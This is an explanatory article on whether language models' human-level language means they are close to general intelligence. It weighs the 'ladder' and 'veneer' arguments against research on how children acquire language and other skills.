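# Does Learning Language at a Human Level Mean That Language Models Are Close to General Intelligence?

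## What is the argument from language to general intelligence?

The argument from language to general intelligence is a way of judging the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with a child's development. Children speak fluently by about the age of five, but they need many more years before they can reason, calculate and work as adults do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use language about as well as adults and can do a good deal of expert work. Some people infer that these programs have covered most of the distance to general intelligence, because they passed the five-year-old's stage some time ago. Others infer that most of the distance remains, because children learn language so quickly that it must be a small part of general intelligence.

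### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

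The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "she poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup", a model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.61, while one that gave it 0.8 gets 0.22. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over billions or trillions of tokens. The trained model then writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

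In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 soon after OpenAI announced its model GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested why this exercise might teach a network more than turns of phrase, a question he called heavily debated. A network can memorise the answers to a few sums, but internet text contains far too many for that, and past some point the most efficient way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, although OpenAI had not designed it to. This ability is now called in-context learning.

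After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a reward when the result is good. So a language model's skill at mathematics may come only partly from learning to predict text.

### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to perform, or learn to perform, the range of cognitive tasks that an educated adult can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability. Writers on AI have never agreed on a definition, and much of the dispute depends on which one is used. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) appeal to an older definition of intelligence as achieving goals across a broad range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They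 object that later writers have replaced it with test scores or the ability to do a share of economically useful work.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson, who described their essay for the university, they think AGI requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They do not think it requires perfection or a humanlike mind, and they point out that no individual person can do every cognitive task either.

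Both camps argue over a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In this "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. Models reached that standard later than he expected and then exceeded it. According to Johnson, researchers found in March 2025 that people in such a test took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time.

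Turing used conversation to test for many abilities, and did not hold that command of language is enough to make something intelligent. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, and he liked the format because it let the interrogator bring in almost any field of human endeavour. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on how hard the interrogator probes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

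### Two arguments from one childhood

No single author sets out either inference from childhood in full. The numbered premises below are a reconstruction from things that various people have said in part, and the names are labels of convenience. The optimistic version can go by the name of the ladder argument:

1. People reach adult competence along one path, with language first, school skills next and expert work last.
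2. A learner's position on this path shows how far it has to go.
3. Language models have mastered language, and they also perform several of the skills that people acquire much later.
4. Therefore language models are near the end of the path, and little remains before general intelligence.

The fullest version of this argument in print is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It compares OpenAI's models to students at different stages of schooling. GPT-2, from 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-4, from 2023, outscored the vast majority of high-school students on college-entrance and advanced-placement exams. Aschenbrenner called the analogy "highly imperfect" but used it to project another jump of the same size by 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's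 chief executive, drew a similar comparison at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He matched the same models to different stages of schooling than Aschenbrenner did.

| Model | Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | Altman, as the BBC quoted him |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | high school student |
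| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | college student |
| GPT-5 | – | PhD-level expert |

The two men's ratings of GPT-3 differ by a whole stage of schooling, which suggests that neither was using a measured scale. Each reported what sort of pupil the model's best work reminded him of. A critique of Aschenbrenner in the national-security publication Lawfare singled out the high-schooler comparison as his first "leap of faith", because it is the baseline for the rest of his case.

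Gwern's 2020 essay reached a related conclusion without appealing to children's ages. Gwern judged GPT-3 to be "a big part" of AGI, though not the whole. He called it an "idiot savant" of text, and said idiot savants differ very little biologically from other people.

The pessimistic version can be called the veneer argument:

1. Children acquire language quickly, and they take many more years to reason, calculate and work as adults do.
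2. The time that people need to acquire a competence shows how large a part of general intelligence it is.
3. Therefore language is the small part.
4. What language models have mastered is mainly language.
5. Therefore most of the distance to general intelligence remains.

The label comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025 as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". His reasons differ from those in the reconstruction. He was thinking of evolution, in which language came late, whereas in childhood it comes early. He thinks language models lack something a squirrel has, the capacity to act, see what happens and learn from it continually.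 He did not mean that school skills are the large part still missing, for he called formal schooling an exception on which nobody should base a theory of learning. In a later interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was somewhat more generous, putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's summary.

Anyone who holds the veneer argument has to explain why the models' later skills don't count against it. Patel pressed Sutton on this, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics involves computation and planning, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. The distinction is reasonable, but it means giving up the order in which children acquire skills as a measure of how close models are to general intelligence. People learn olympiad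 mathematics very late, if at all, and Sutton does not count it as evidence that models are most of the way there.

Both arguments use the age at which people acquire a skill to measure distance to general intelligence. The ladder argument treats each age as a step, and the veneer argument counts the years between them. Suppose someone speaks fluently at five and finishes a doctorate at twenty-five. Under the ladder argument, a model that answers doctoral questions has reached that person's last step, but under the veneer argument, language accounts for only five of the twenty-five years. The ages can measure something about a machine only if children learn some skills late because those skills are hard, and if whatever is hard for a child is also hard for a neural network.

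One can also reject what the two sides agree on. In *Learning Language is Harder Than You Think*, a post written before GPT-4's release in 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepted that children have essentially mastered language by age three, from little input, but denied that this makes language simple. English speakers immediately understand that John does the pleasing in "John is eager to please" and that someone else does it in "John is easy to please", yet linguists have needed a whole dissertation to explain why. Marcus also held that no existing machine had acquired language, because none could go from sentences to meanings and back. His complaint that models of the GPT-3 generation showed "very little real coherence" no longer applies to current systems. His point about children still holds, because how fast something is learned depends on the learner as well as on what is being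 learned.

### Performing a skill and learning it

Human-level performance means doing a task as well as people do, regardless of how one learned it. Human-level learning means acquiring a skill from about as much experience as a person needs. In children the two usually occur together, so parents and teachers rarely need to distinguish them.

Suppose a ten-year-old and a language model each score 90 per cent on a test of fractions. The child's teacher can reasonably expect her to cope with percentages next term, because she learned fractions in a few weeks of lessons and will probably learn percentages in a few more. The model may have trained on more worked fractions than the girl will see in her life. Its score is good evidence that it can do fractions, but poor evidence of how much training it would need to learn something its training did not cover. Someone who says that the model "is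 at the level of a ten-year-old, so it will soon be at the level of a fifteen-year-old" is assuming that because it performs as well as the child, it also learns as she does.

The ladder argument makes the same shift. Premise 3 is about what models can do, while premise 2 is plausible only for a learner that climbs as children do. The veneer argument makes the same mistake in reverse, moving from how quickly children learn language to how much a machine still lacks. Machines did not learn language quickly. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens, according to *Situational Awareness*. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an advice page on a Wellesley College website, estimates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day.

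In his 1950 paper, Turing treated human-level performance and human-level learning separately. His imitation game tests performance. He estimated that sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program to pass it by hand, but he wanted a faster method. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed human-level learning when he supposed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Today's models do well at the imitation game after a very different amount of training, so their success is no evidence that anyone has built Turing's child machine.

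Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the models. Marcus remarked that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gives no insight into how people learn Go. One can accept that and still say that AlphaGo plays Go. Chen and his colleagues reason in roughly this way about general intelligence. Bergen grants, in Johnson's account, that language models learned through processes unlike human learning, but the four do not think that intelligence has to follow the human pattern. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues instead that a system that is bad at learning has at best a narrow intelligence, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On the definition given earlier, "perform, or learn to perform", a machine that could already do everything an educated adult can do would qualify however it had learned. How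 it learns starts to matter if there are gaps in what it can do, or if the work changes and it has to master a task for which no large body of examples exists.

### Three meanings of "close"

People who say that language models are close to general intelligence may mean that the models lack only a few skills, that the present method needs only a small change, or that general intelligence is only a few years away. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

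Chen and his colleagues judge models by their skills, and Johnson describes them as sorting the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They hold that leading models have met the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

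In 2020, Gwern argued for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules, given enough computing power and varied enough data. On this view, progress after GPT-3 would come mostly from scaling up the same method. According to Patel's summary, Sutton rejects this view, arguing that language models cannot learn on the job, that no increase in scale will change that, and that a new architecture will have to replace them.

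Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", because more computing power and better algorithms would together give models about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective computing power within four years of its release.

A single missing skill could require a new method, which could arrive next year or in thirty years. So even if Sutton is right about the architecture, Aschenbrenner's date could still be right. Aschenbrenner himself expected internet text to run short, and thought the existing approach to pretraining would eventually stall without a new technique for learning more from less data.

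## How long do children take to learn language and other skills?

The ladder and veneer arguments are broadly right about the order in which children acquire skills, but both depend on a tidier timetable than children follow. People keep learning their first language well after age five, and the years before five contain a very large number of hours to learn in.

The ages below are rounded textbook figures for children who grow up in countries with schools. Children differ by months on the early skills and by years on the later ones.

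| Skill | Typical age | Does anyone teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling speech sounds apart | First months | No |
| Expecting solid objects to behave like solid objects | 3–5 months, on tests of looking | No |
| Picking words out of continuous speech | About 8 months | No |
| First words | About 12 months | No, though adults talk to the child |
| Walking | About 12 months | No |
| Putting two words together | 18–24 months | No |
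| Knowing what number words mean | 2½–4 years | Informally, through counting games |
| Most everyday grammar | 3–5 years | No |
| Understanding that someone can hold a false belief | 4–5 years | No |
| Reading simple texts | 5–7 years | Yes |
| Simple addition and subtraction | 5–7 years | Yes |
| Telling a well-organised story | 9–10 years | Partly |
| Working out from context what a text leaves unsaid | Throughout the school years | Partly |
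| Rarer and more complex grammar | 5 years to adulthood | Partly, through reading and school |
| Changing one variable at a time in an experiment | 9–12 years, and many adults never do it reliably | Yes |
| Planning and self-control | Improve until about 20 | Partly |
| Driving | 17 or over in Britain | Yes |
| Professional expertise | Mid-twenties or later | Yes |

### Language in the first five years

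Babies can tell many speech sounds apart within a few months of birth, including pairs that their own language does not use and their parents struggle to distinguish. By their first birthday, they have lost much of this ability for foreign sounds, as they learn which differences to ignore. Infants can also tell languages apart by sight, and that ability declines between six and eight months, according to *Age-related sensitive periods influence visual language discrimination in adults*.

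Speech has no reliable gaps between words, so an infant has to work out where words begin and end. Saffran, Aslin and Newport showed in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996) that infants can do this from statistics alone. They played eight-month-olds two minutes of computer-generated speech made of four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability of the next syllable fell to about a third. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that straddled two words than to the words themselves, which suggests that they had grown used to the words. Two minutes is very little experience, but four invented words are much easier to pick out than the words of English.

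Most children say their first recognisable word at around twelve months. After that, researchers usually track vocabulary by asking parents to tick the words their child says on a standard list. A typical child says a handful of words at twelve months and around 300 at twenty-four. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed such lists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. He wanted to know whether their vocabularies grew only because they had heard more speech, or also because they were getting better at learning from it.

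In Frank's model, a child gets a little closer to learning a word each time they hear it. The odds that the child says a given word rise in proportion to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures how much learning speeds up. If κ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lower figure, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A child with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying a word at twelve months would have about a 60 per cent chance at twenty-four months, compared with 0.2 per cent if κ were 1.

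Children need fewer examples of a word as they get older. In Frank's illustration, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. He suggests that older children process speech faster, remember more of it and use the words they know to work out the ones they don't. His evidence is how well different models fit the data, since researchers can't experimentally speed up a child's development. Also, parents' reports reflect both how many words a child knows and how readily the child talks.

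### Language after five

By age five, most children speak in long and mostly correct sentences. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) write in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that there is still debate about how children acquire syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, in a few years and from limited exposure. Five-year-olds still have room to improve, and adults notice even very rare errors. Preschoolers say things like "runned" and "breaked" in only about 0.75 per cent of their utterances, so a listener would have to hear 92 utterances to have an even chance of catching one. Yet these are among the mistakes people notice most often in young children's speech. A short test can easily miss a difference of that size between a child and an adult.

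Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, got round this problem by testing a huge number of people. They put a grammar quiz online that took less than ten minutes and ended with a guess at each person's native language and dialect of English. People enjoyed the guesses enough to share the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The final sample was 669,498 people aged from 7 to 89, about 246,000 of whom had grown up speaking only English. For some questions, people judged whether a sentence such as "Who whom kissed?" was grammatical, and for others they matched a sentence to a picture. The researchers scored only the 95 questions that at least 70 per cent of native-speaking adults in each of thirteen dialects answered the same way.

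The youngest native speakers, who were about seven, already did very well, which suggests that they knew most of English grammar. But scores kept rising with age until about 30. Most of the improvement came in the first ten to twenty years of life, and the later gains were modest, which is probably why people don't notice them in conversation. People who started learning English in their late twenties while living among English speakers never matched adult natives, but they eventually outscored the seven-year-old natives.

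An invented example shows how language can be mostly in place early and still take decades to finish. Suppose a child closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap to full knowledge every year. After five years the child has 67 per cent of the grammar, after ten years 89 per cent, and after twenty years 99 per cent. Hartshorne and colleagues modelled learning in this general way, with the equation

*g*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫ *E r* d*t*),

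where *g* is the share of the grammar that a person has learned by age *t*, *r* is the rate of learning and *E* is a discount for people who hear less English. The integral runs from the age at which the person first meets the language to the person's current age.

The improvement up to 30 may not be due to age alone. The researchers compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow anyone from seven to thirty, so the adults may have differed from the children in other ways. For example, different sorts of people may take a grammar quiz at different ages. Schooling matters too. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of adult native speakers on the same picture-matching test of grammar. One group, which roughly reflected the British population, averaged 13.7 years of full-time education and scored 93 on average, with individual scores between 73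 and 100. The other group, with 15.9 years of education, averaged 97, and nobody in it scored below 83. Adults therefore don't all end up with the same grammar, and some of what people gain after age five may come from reading and school.

Children can fairly be called fluent by five, but they are still learning language. Some children in primary school still misunderstand Marcus's example "John is easy to please", thinking that John is the one doing the pleasing. Grammar is also only part of language. Five-year-olds usually tell a story as a string of events, and only later organise it around a problem and explain why the characters act as they do. They also miss much of what speakers and writers imply. Vocabulary can keep growing throughout life.

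### When does the ability to learn a language decline?

Hartshorne and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people become worse at learning grammar as they age. Researchers had usually compared how well people eventually speak a language that they started learning at different ages. This can make the ability to learn seem to decline earlier than it does. If the ability collapsed at 15 but complete mastery took ten years, anyone who started after five would fall short, even though a ten-year-old would be learning just as fast as a five-year-old. Adults do better than children in the first months of learning a language, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and draw on the language they already speak.

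With so many people, the researchers could separate the effects of current age, starting age and years of experience. In the model that fitted best, the learning rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. This model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with 66 per cent for a model in which the rate never changed. They concluded that people have to start by about age 10 to 12 to reach a native level, because those who start later don't have enough time before their learning slows.

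The critics had reasonable questions, such as how precise the figure of 17.4 was and whether the shape of the equation had produced the sharp drop. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, tried to answer them. They enlarged the sample to 1,131,401 people, used a scoring method that accounted for the difficulty of the test questions, and added an equation that could fit a gradual decline as easily as a sudden one. They defined the start of the decline as the age at which the learning rate had fallen to 95 per cent of its original level. Their four estimates were between 17.9 and 18.3 years, with confidence intervals spanning about 17 to 19.4. They acknowledged that the result might not hold for languages other than English, and that differences in education or social class could still be distorting it.

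van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the 2018 data and disagreed. When they fitted the groups separately, a model without a sudden break did better for people who had grown up speaking only English, for bilinguals and for those who had moved into an English-speaking setting early. They found a break only in people who had learned English outside an English-speaking country, at 18.6 years, and in those who had arrived in one later, at 19.0. They interpret these breaks as effects of schooling, since many people leave school at about that age, and think that changes in people's lives explain them better than changes in the brain.

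Nobody has settled when the sensitive period for grammar ends. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* mentions an estimate as early as age three and a half. But the finding that native speakers improve after age seven comes directly from their scores, so it does not depend on which model of decline is right.

### The other skills

Infants seem to expect objects to behave in certain ways long before they can talk. In a common kind of experiment, researchers show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a screen that appears to swing through a solid box, and time how long the baby looks at each. From about three to five months, babies tend to look longer at the impossible event. Some psychologists attribute this to core knowledge, a set of expectations they believe are innate, while others suspect that babies simply find some displays more interesting. Children usually start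 walking at around twelve months, but the healthy range is about nine to eighteen months.

Children can say number words well before they understand them. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but if an adult asks for three toy fish, they hand over a random handful. They usually learn what "one" means first, then "two" some months later, then "three". At about three and a half or four, they understand that the last number in a count tells them how many things there are. A child can say "three" more than a year before knowing what it means, so the age at which children learn a number word depends heavily on whether the test measures saying it or understanding it.

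In the usual test of false belief, one doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is, while most five-year-olds say the basket. Deaf children who gain access to a language late also tend to pass this test late, so understanding false belief may not develop entirely separately from language.

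From about five, more of the skills children learn need a teacher. Children pick up speech from the people around them, but very few learn to read without being taught. Most spend two or three years learning to turn letters into sounds before they can read comfortably. Arithmetic starts with small sums at five or six, and fractions still trouble many children at eleven or twelve. Many nine- and ten-year-olds can learn to test one variable at a time from a short lesson, but few work it out alone. For example, a child who wants to know whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll further should keep the ball and the surface the same.

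Some skills also develop slowly without formal lessons. Schools rarely teach planning and self-control directly, yet both improve throughout adolescence. Hartshorne and colleagues cite evidence that working memory, face recognition and the ability to estimate magnitudes also keep developing into adolescence or adulthood. They see the long development of grammar as part of the same pattern. The idea that children absorb language early and learn everything else later with effort therefore oversimplifies both kinds of learning.

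Another reason people learn some skills late is that they start late. Most people in Britain have to wait until they are 17 to start learning to drive, according to the government's guide *How Pass Plus training works*, and doctors and engineers usually begin their professional training at about 18. Chess is a demanding intellectual skill with no minimum age. Sergey Karjakin became a grandmaster at 12 years and 7 months, and Magnus Carlsen became one at 13, although he had hardly played until he was 8.

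### Counting hours instead of years

The age at which someone acquires a skill is a poor measure of how much experience it took. A young child who is awake for 12 hours a day has 12 × 365 × 5 = 21,900 waking hours over five years.

Learning to drive takes far less time. According to Collingwood's *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*, an advice page from a British insurer, research by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency found that learners take around 45 hours of professional lessons on average. The page also recommends at least 22 hours of private practice. The total of 67 hours is less than six of the child's waking days. This is the time needed to reach the standard of the test, and the government's page *Learning to drive and practising* encourages people to get more experience than they strictly need because it is likely to make them safer afterwards.

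Chess is at the other extreme. Among 104 players who filled in a questionnaire at clubs and tournaments in Buenos Aires, 34 had reached master level, a rating of 2200, and had given enough information to work out how long it took. They had needed an average of 11,053 hours of study, practice and games. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608. Some other players had put in more than 25,000 hours and were still not masters. These figures are rough because they rely on people's memories of how many hours a week they had played in each year of their lives, but poor memory is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

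| Skill | Usual age | Hours | What the hours include |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language, to the level of a five-year-old | 5 | 21,900 | All waking time |
| Driving, to the standard of the British test | 17 or over | About 67 | Lessons and recommended private practice |
| Chess, to master level | Teens or later | 11,053 on average | Study, practice and games |

People learn language at a younger age than they master chess or learn to drive, but it takes about twice as many hours as mastering chess and more than 300 times as many as learning to drive. The veneer argument's figure for language is small because it is based on calendar years rather than hours, which add up to a very large number.

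As a measure of practice, 21,900 hours is certainly too high. Babies sleep more than five-year-olds, so 12 waking hours a day is a high estimate for the first year or two. Children also spend much of the day eating, playing alone or looking at things while nobody is talking. Even when someone is talking, as Frank notes, the child may be overhearing a conversation meant for others or may have no way of telling what the words refer to. Children are also learning to walk, handle objects and get on with other people during the same hours, so not all of that time should count as language practice.

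Learning language takes far more time than learning to drive, under any reasonable estimate of a child's daily practice. To bring the total for language down to 67 hours, a child would have to spend only about two minutes a day on it for five years. The comparison with chess is much less certain. A child would need to spend about six hours a day listening, talking or otherwise learning language over those five years to match the average master's 11,053 hours. At two hours a day, the total would be 3,650 hours, only a little more than the fastest master needed. So language takes longer to learn than ordinary adult skills such as driving, but we can't conclude from these estimates that it takes more practice than chess mastery.

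How much a person learns in an hour also varies with age. Frank's results imply that a child approaching three gets much more from an hour of speech than a one-year-old. In chess, an early start seems to help. Burgoyne (2019) found that players who became serious about the game later reached lower peak ratings, even after accounting for experience, although the effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.15). In the Buenos Aires group, about one in four of those who became serious by age twelve reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who became serious later. Some of this advantage may be because talented or keen children start sooner.

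The endpoints for the three skills also represent different levels of ability. A driving test sets a minimum standard that most adults can meet, while few chess players become masters. A five-year-old's language is ordinary for that age and below the adult level. Counting up to age 17.4, when Hartshorne and colleagues think learning starts to slow, would give more than 76,000 hours at the same 12 hours a day.

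The figures for driving and chess leave out what the learner already knew. A seventeen-year-old taking a first driving lesson has years of practice judging speed and distance, and can understand the instructor. Someone who had to learn all this from the driver's seat would need far more than 67 hours.

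## Does learning a skill early mean that the skill is easy?

The ladder and veneer arguments both rely on the age at which children learn a skill as a sign of its difficulty. But babies, like learner drivers, don't start from nothing, and their brains grow while they learn.

At least four things besides difficulty affect when a skill appears: what children inherit, how mature their brains are, how much relevant experience they get and whether anyone teaches them. Experience matters even for single words. The average child says "ball" by 15 months but still doesn't say "country" at 30 months, according to Coffey and Snedeker (2024), in *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition*. Children tend to start with words they hear often and can easily picture.

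### What children inherit

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues that humans have six innate systems of core knowledge, each of which works automatically and unconsciously and deals with one kind of thing, such as objects, agents, number or space. For example, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants expect objects not to hover in mid-air or blink in and out of existence, and expect agents to pursue goals efficiently.

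Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that went behind one screen and reappeared from behind another, without crossing the gap between them. Other infants saw a matching event that was physically possible. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, a later study of the same question in dogs, reports that infants who had seen the impossible event explored the toy more and were more likely to learn something new about it. How they explored also suited what they had seen, as infants tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float.

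An 11-month-old has had 11 months to learn how toys behave, so this experiment can't show that the expectations are innate. Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence, because researchers can control everything the chicks see. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* cites experiments in which such chicks already had expectations about which objects a screen could hide. But unlike human babies, chicks have to walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so evolution may have prepared the two species differently.

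Most of the evidence from infants comes from how long they look at surprising events. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) argues that this method depends on too many questionable assumptions. Measuring something other than looking time can give a different answer. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' pupils and found evidence that 18-month-olds kept track of hidden objects, but no such evidence for 10-month-olds. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) accept that Spelke has assembled a great deal of evidence, but object that calling core knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained.

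If Spelke is right, babies understand solid objects early because evolution gave them most of that understanding, which might be very hard to build into a machine that inherits nothing. Her critics think babies learn it from months of looking and touching, but nobody knows how much of that experience they would need.

### What children have to be taught

The psychologist David Geary divides abilities into two groups. Biologically primary abilities, such as speaking, recognising faces and finding one's way around, are those people evolved to acquire. Biologically secondary abilities, such as reading and algebra, are cultural inventions of the last few thousand years. *Evolution and education* (Geary, 2010) uses this distinction to explain why most children learn to speak with little effort but struggle to learn to read several years later, when their minds are more mature.

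Reading relies on the language a child already has, but the child must deliberately pay attention to it in a new way. A beginner has to notice that "bat" contains three sounds, hold them in mind and connect each one with a letter. Geary points out that children do not learn to sound out new words by playing with books, although they do get better at shooting by playing with a bow and arrow.

He thinks evolution also affects what children want to practise. In one study he cites, children and adolescents were least happy when doing homework, listening to lectures and doing mathematics, and happiest when talking with friends. Children therefore get thousands of hours of practice at conversation without anyone arranging it, while adults have to set aside time to teach fractions and persuade children to pay attention.

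The theory assumes a fairly clear division between the two groups, as ProSocial World's *Is The Ability To Learn Language Different From The Ability To Learn* (2014) notes, but some skills are hard to place. Infants may have a rough sense of number, toddlers pick up number words from counting games, and algebra has to be taught. Nobody can observe how these abilities evolved, but the practical difference between speech and reading doesn't depend on that history. Children learn to read at five or six largely because that is when schools teach them, and for most of human history almost nobody learned to read at any age.

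### What is easy for a machine

Children learn arithmetic late, but Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s, three centuries before any machine could hold even a simple conversation. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

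Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the parts of the brain that do this are large and highly refined. He believed that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that people find it difficult because they have not yet mastered it. Like Sutton, he used the image of a veneer, but for him it was deliberate reasoning.

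The paradox described computers fairly well in the 1980s, when they followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. It is less accurate now that neural networks can learn from examples to recognise images and use language. However, machines still don't acquire skills in the order that people do. In a talk described in the 2025 MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum said that some systems are better than human biologists at protein folding but don't know what a cell or a body is.

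### Children who start English at four

Inheritance and teaching are fairly easy to tell apart from difficulty. Brain maturation is harder to tell apart from it, because babies learning to talk know almost nothing of their language and also have immature brains. They might speak in single words because they can't yet put two ideas together or because they don't know enough words, and both limits ease at about the same time.

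Children adopted from abroad make it possible to separate the effects of immaturity from those of learning a new language. A four-year-old who moves from China to the United States has a more mature brain than a baby but knows no English. She hears English from her new parents during meals and games, as a baby would, and usually has no books or bilingual friends to explain it. If babies go through the early stages of language because they are immature, she should skip those stages, but if the stages come from the problem of working out a new language, she should go through them too.

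Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007), in *Starting Over*, studied 27 children adopted from China at an average age of four. Using a parents' checklist of 680 words, the researchers compared each child with an American infant who had a vocabulary of about the same size. The two groups were very similar. Children with small vocabularies knew mostly nouns, spoke in short utterances and left out grammatical pieces such as word endings. As their vocabularies grew, they added verbs, small words such as prepositions, and endings. But the adopted children moved through these stages much faster. After three months in the United States, their vocabularies rivalled those of American two-year-olds, who had been talking for about a year.

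Many of these children had already passed the earliest stages when the study began. So Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2012), in *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise*, enrolled preschoolers within a month of their arrival and followed them for about a year. They compared these preschoolers with children adopted as babies, so that both groups had adoptive parents and a similar start in life.

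| | Adopted before 16 months | Adopted at 2½ to 5½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main analysis | 14 | 9 |
| Initial rate of learning | 23 words a month | 85 words a month |
| Vocabulary when they sometimes combined words | About 80 words | About 80 words |
| Vocabulary when they often combined words | About 230 words | About 230 words |
| Knew a word for the past or future by 400 words | 4 of 14 | 8 of 9 |

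Eight of the nine preschoolers went through a stage of speaking English mainly in single words. The ninth child's family sent its first recordings after three months, when the child might already have passed that stage. Two of the children still spoke their first language in longer utterances during the single-word stage, so they were able to put words together but couldn't yet do it in English.

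The last row of the table shows one of two exceptions to the shared pattern. The preschoolers learned words such as "yesterday" and "later" at an earlier stage than the infants did, and the same was true of adjectives for behaviour and inner states, such as "hungry", "scared" and "naughty". Infants may have trouble with the ideas behind these words, or the preschoolers may have had a head start because they had already learned similar words in Russian or Chinese.

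Coffey and Snedeker later compared the individual words known by 53 adopted preschoolers and 53 infants with vocabularies of the same size. Both groups tended to know words that were common and easy to picture, although being easy to picture mattered slightly less for the preschoolers. Coffey and Snedeker concluded that children learn words in the order they do mainly because their knowledge of the language grows.

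Only nine of the twenty preschoolers who began the 2012 study were in its main analysis, though the results were generally the same when the researchers included everyone. A more important limit of these studies is that the preschoolers were older than the infants and had already learned one language. Either difference could explain why the preschoolers learned English faster, and Snedeker and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

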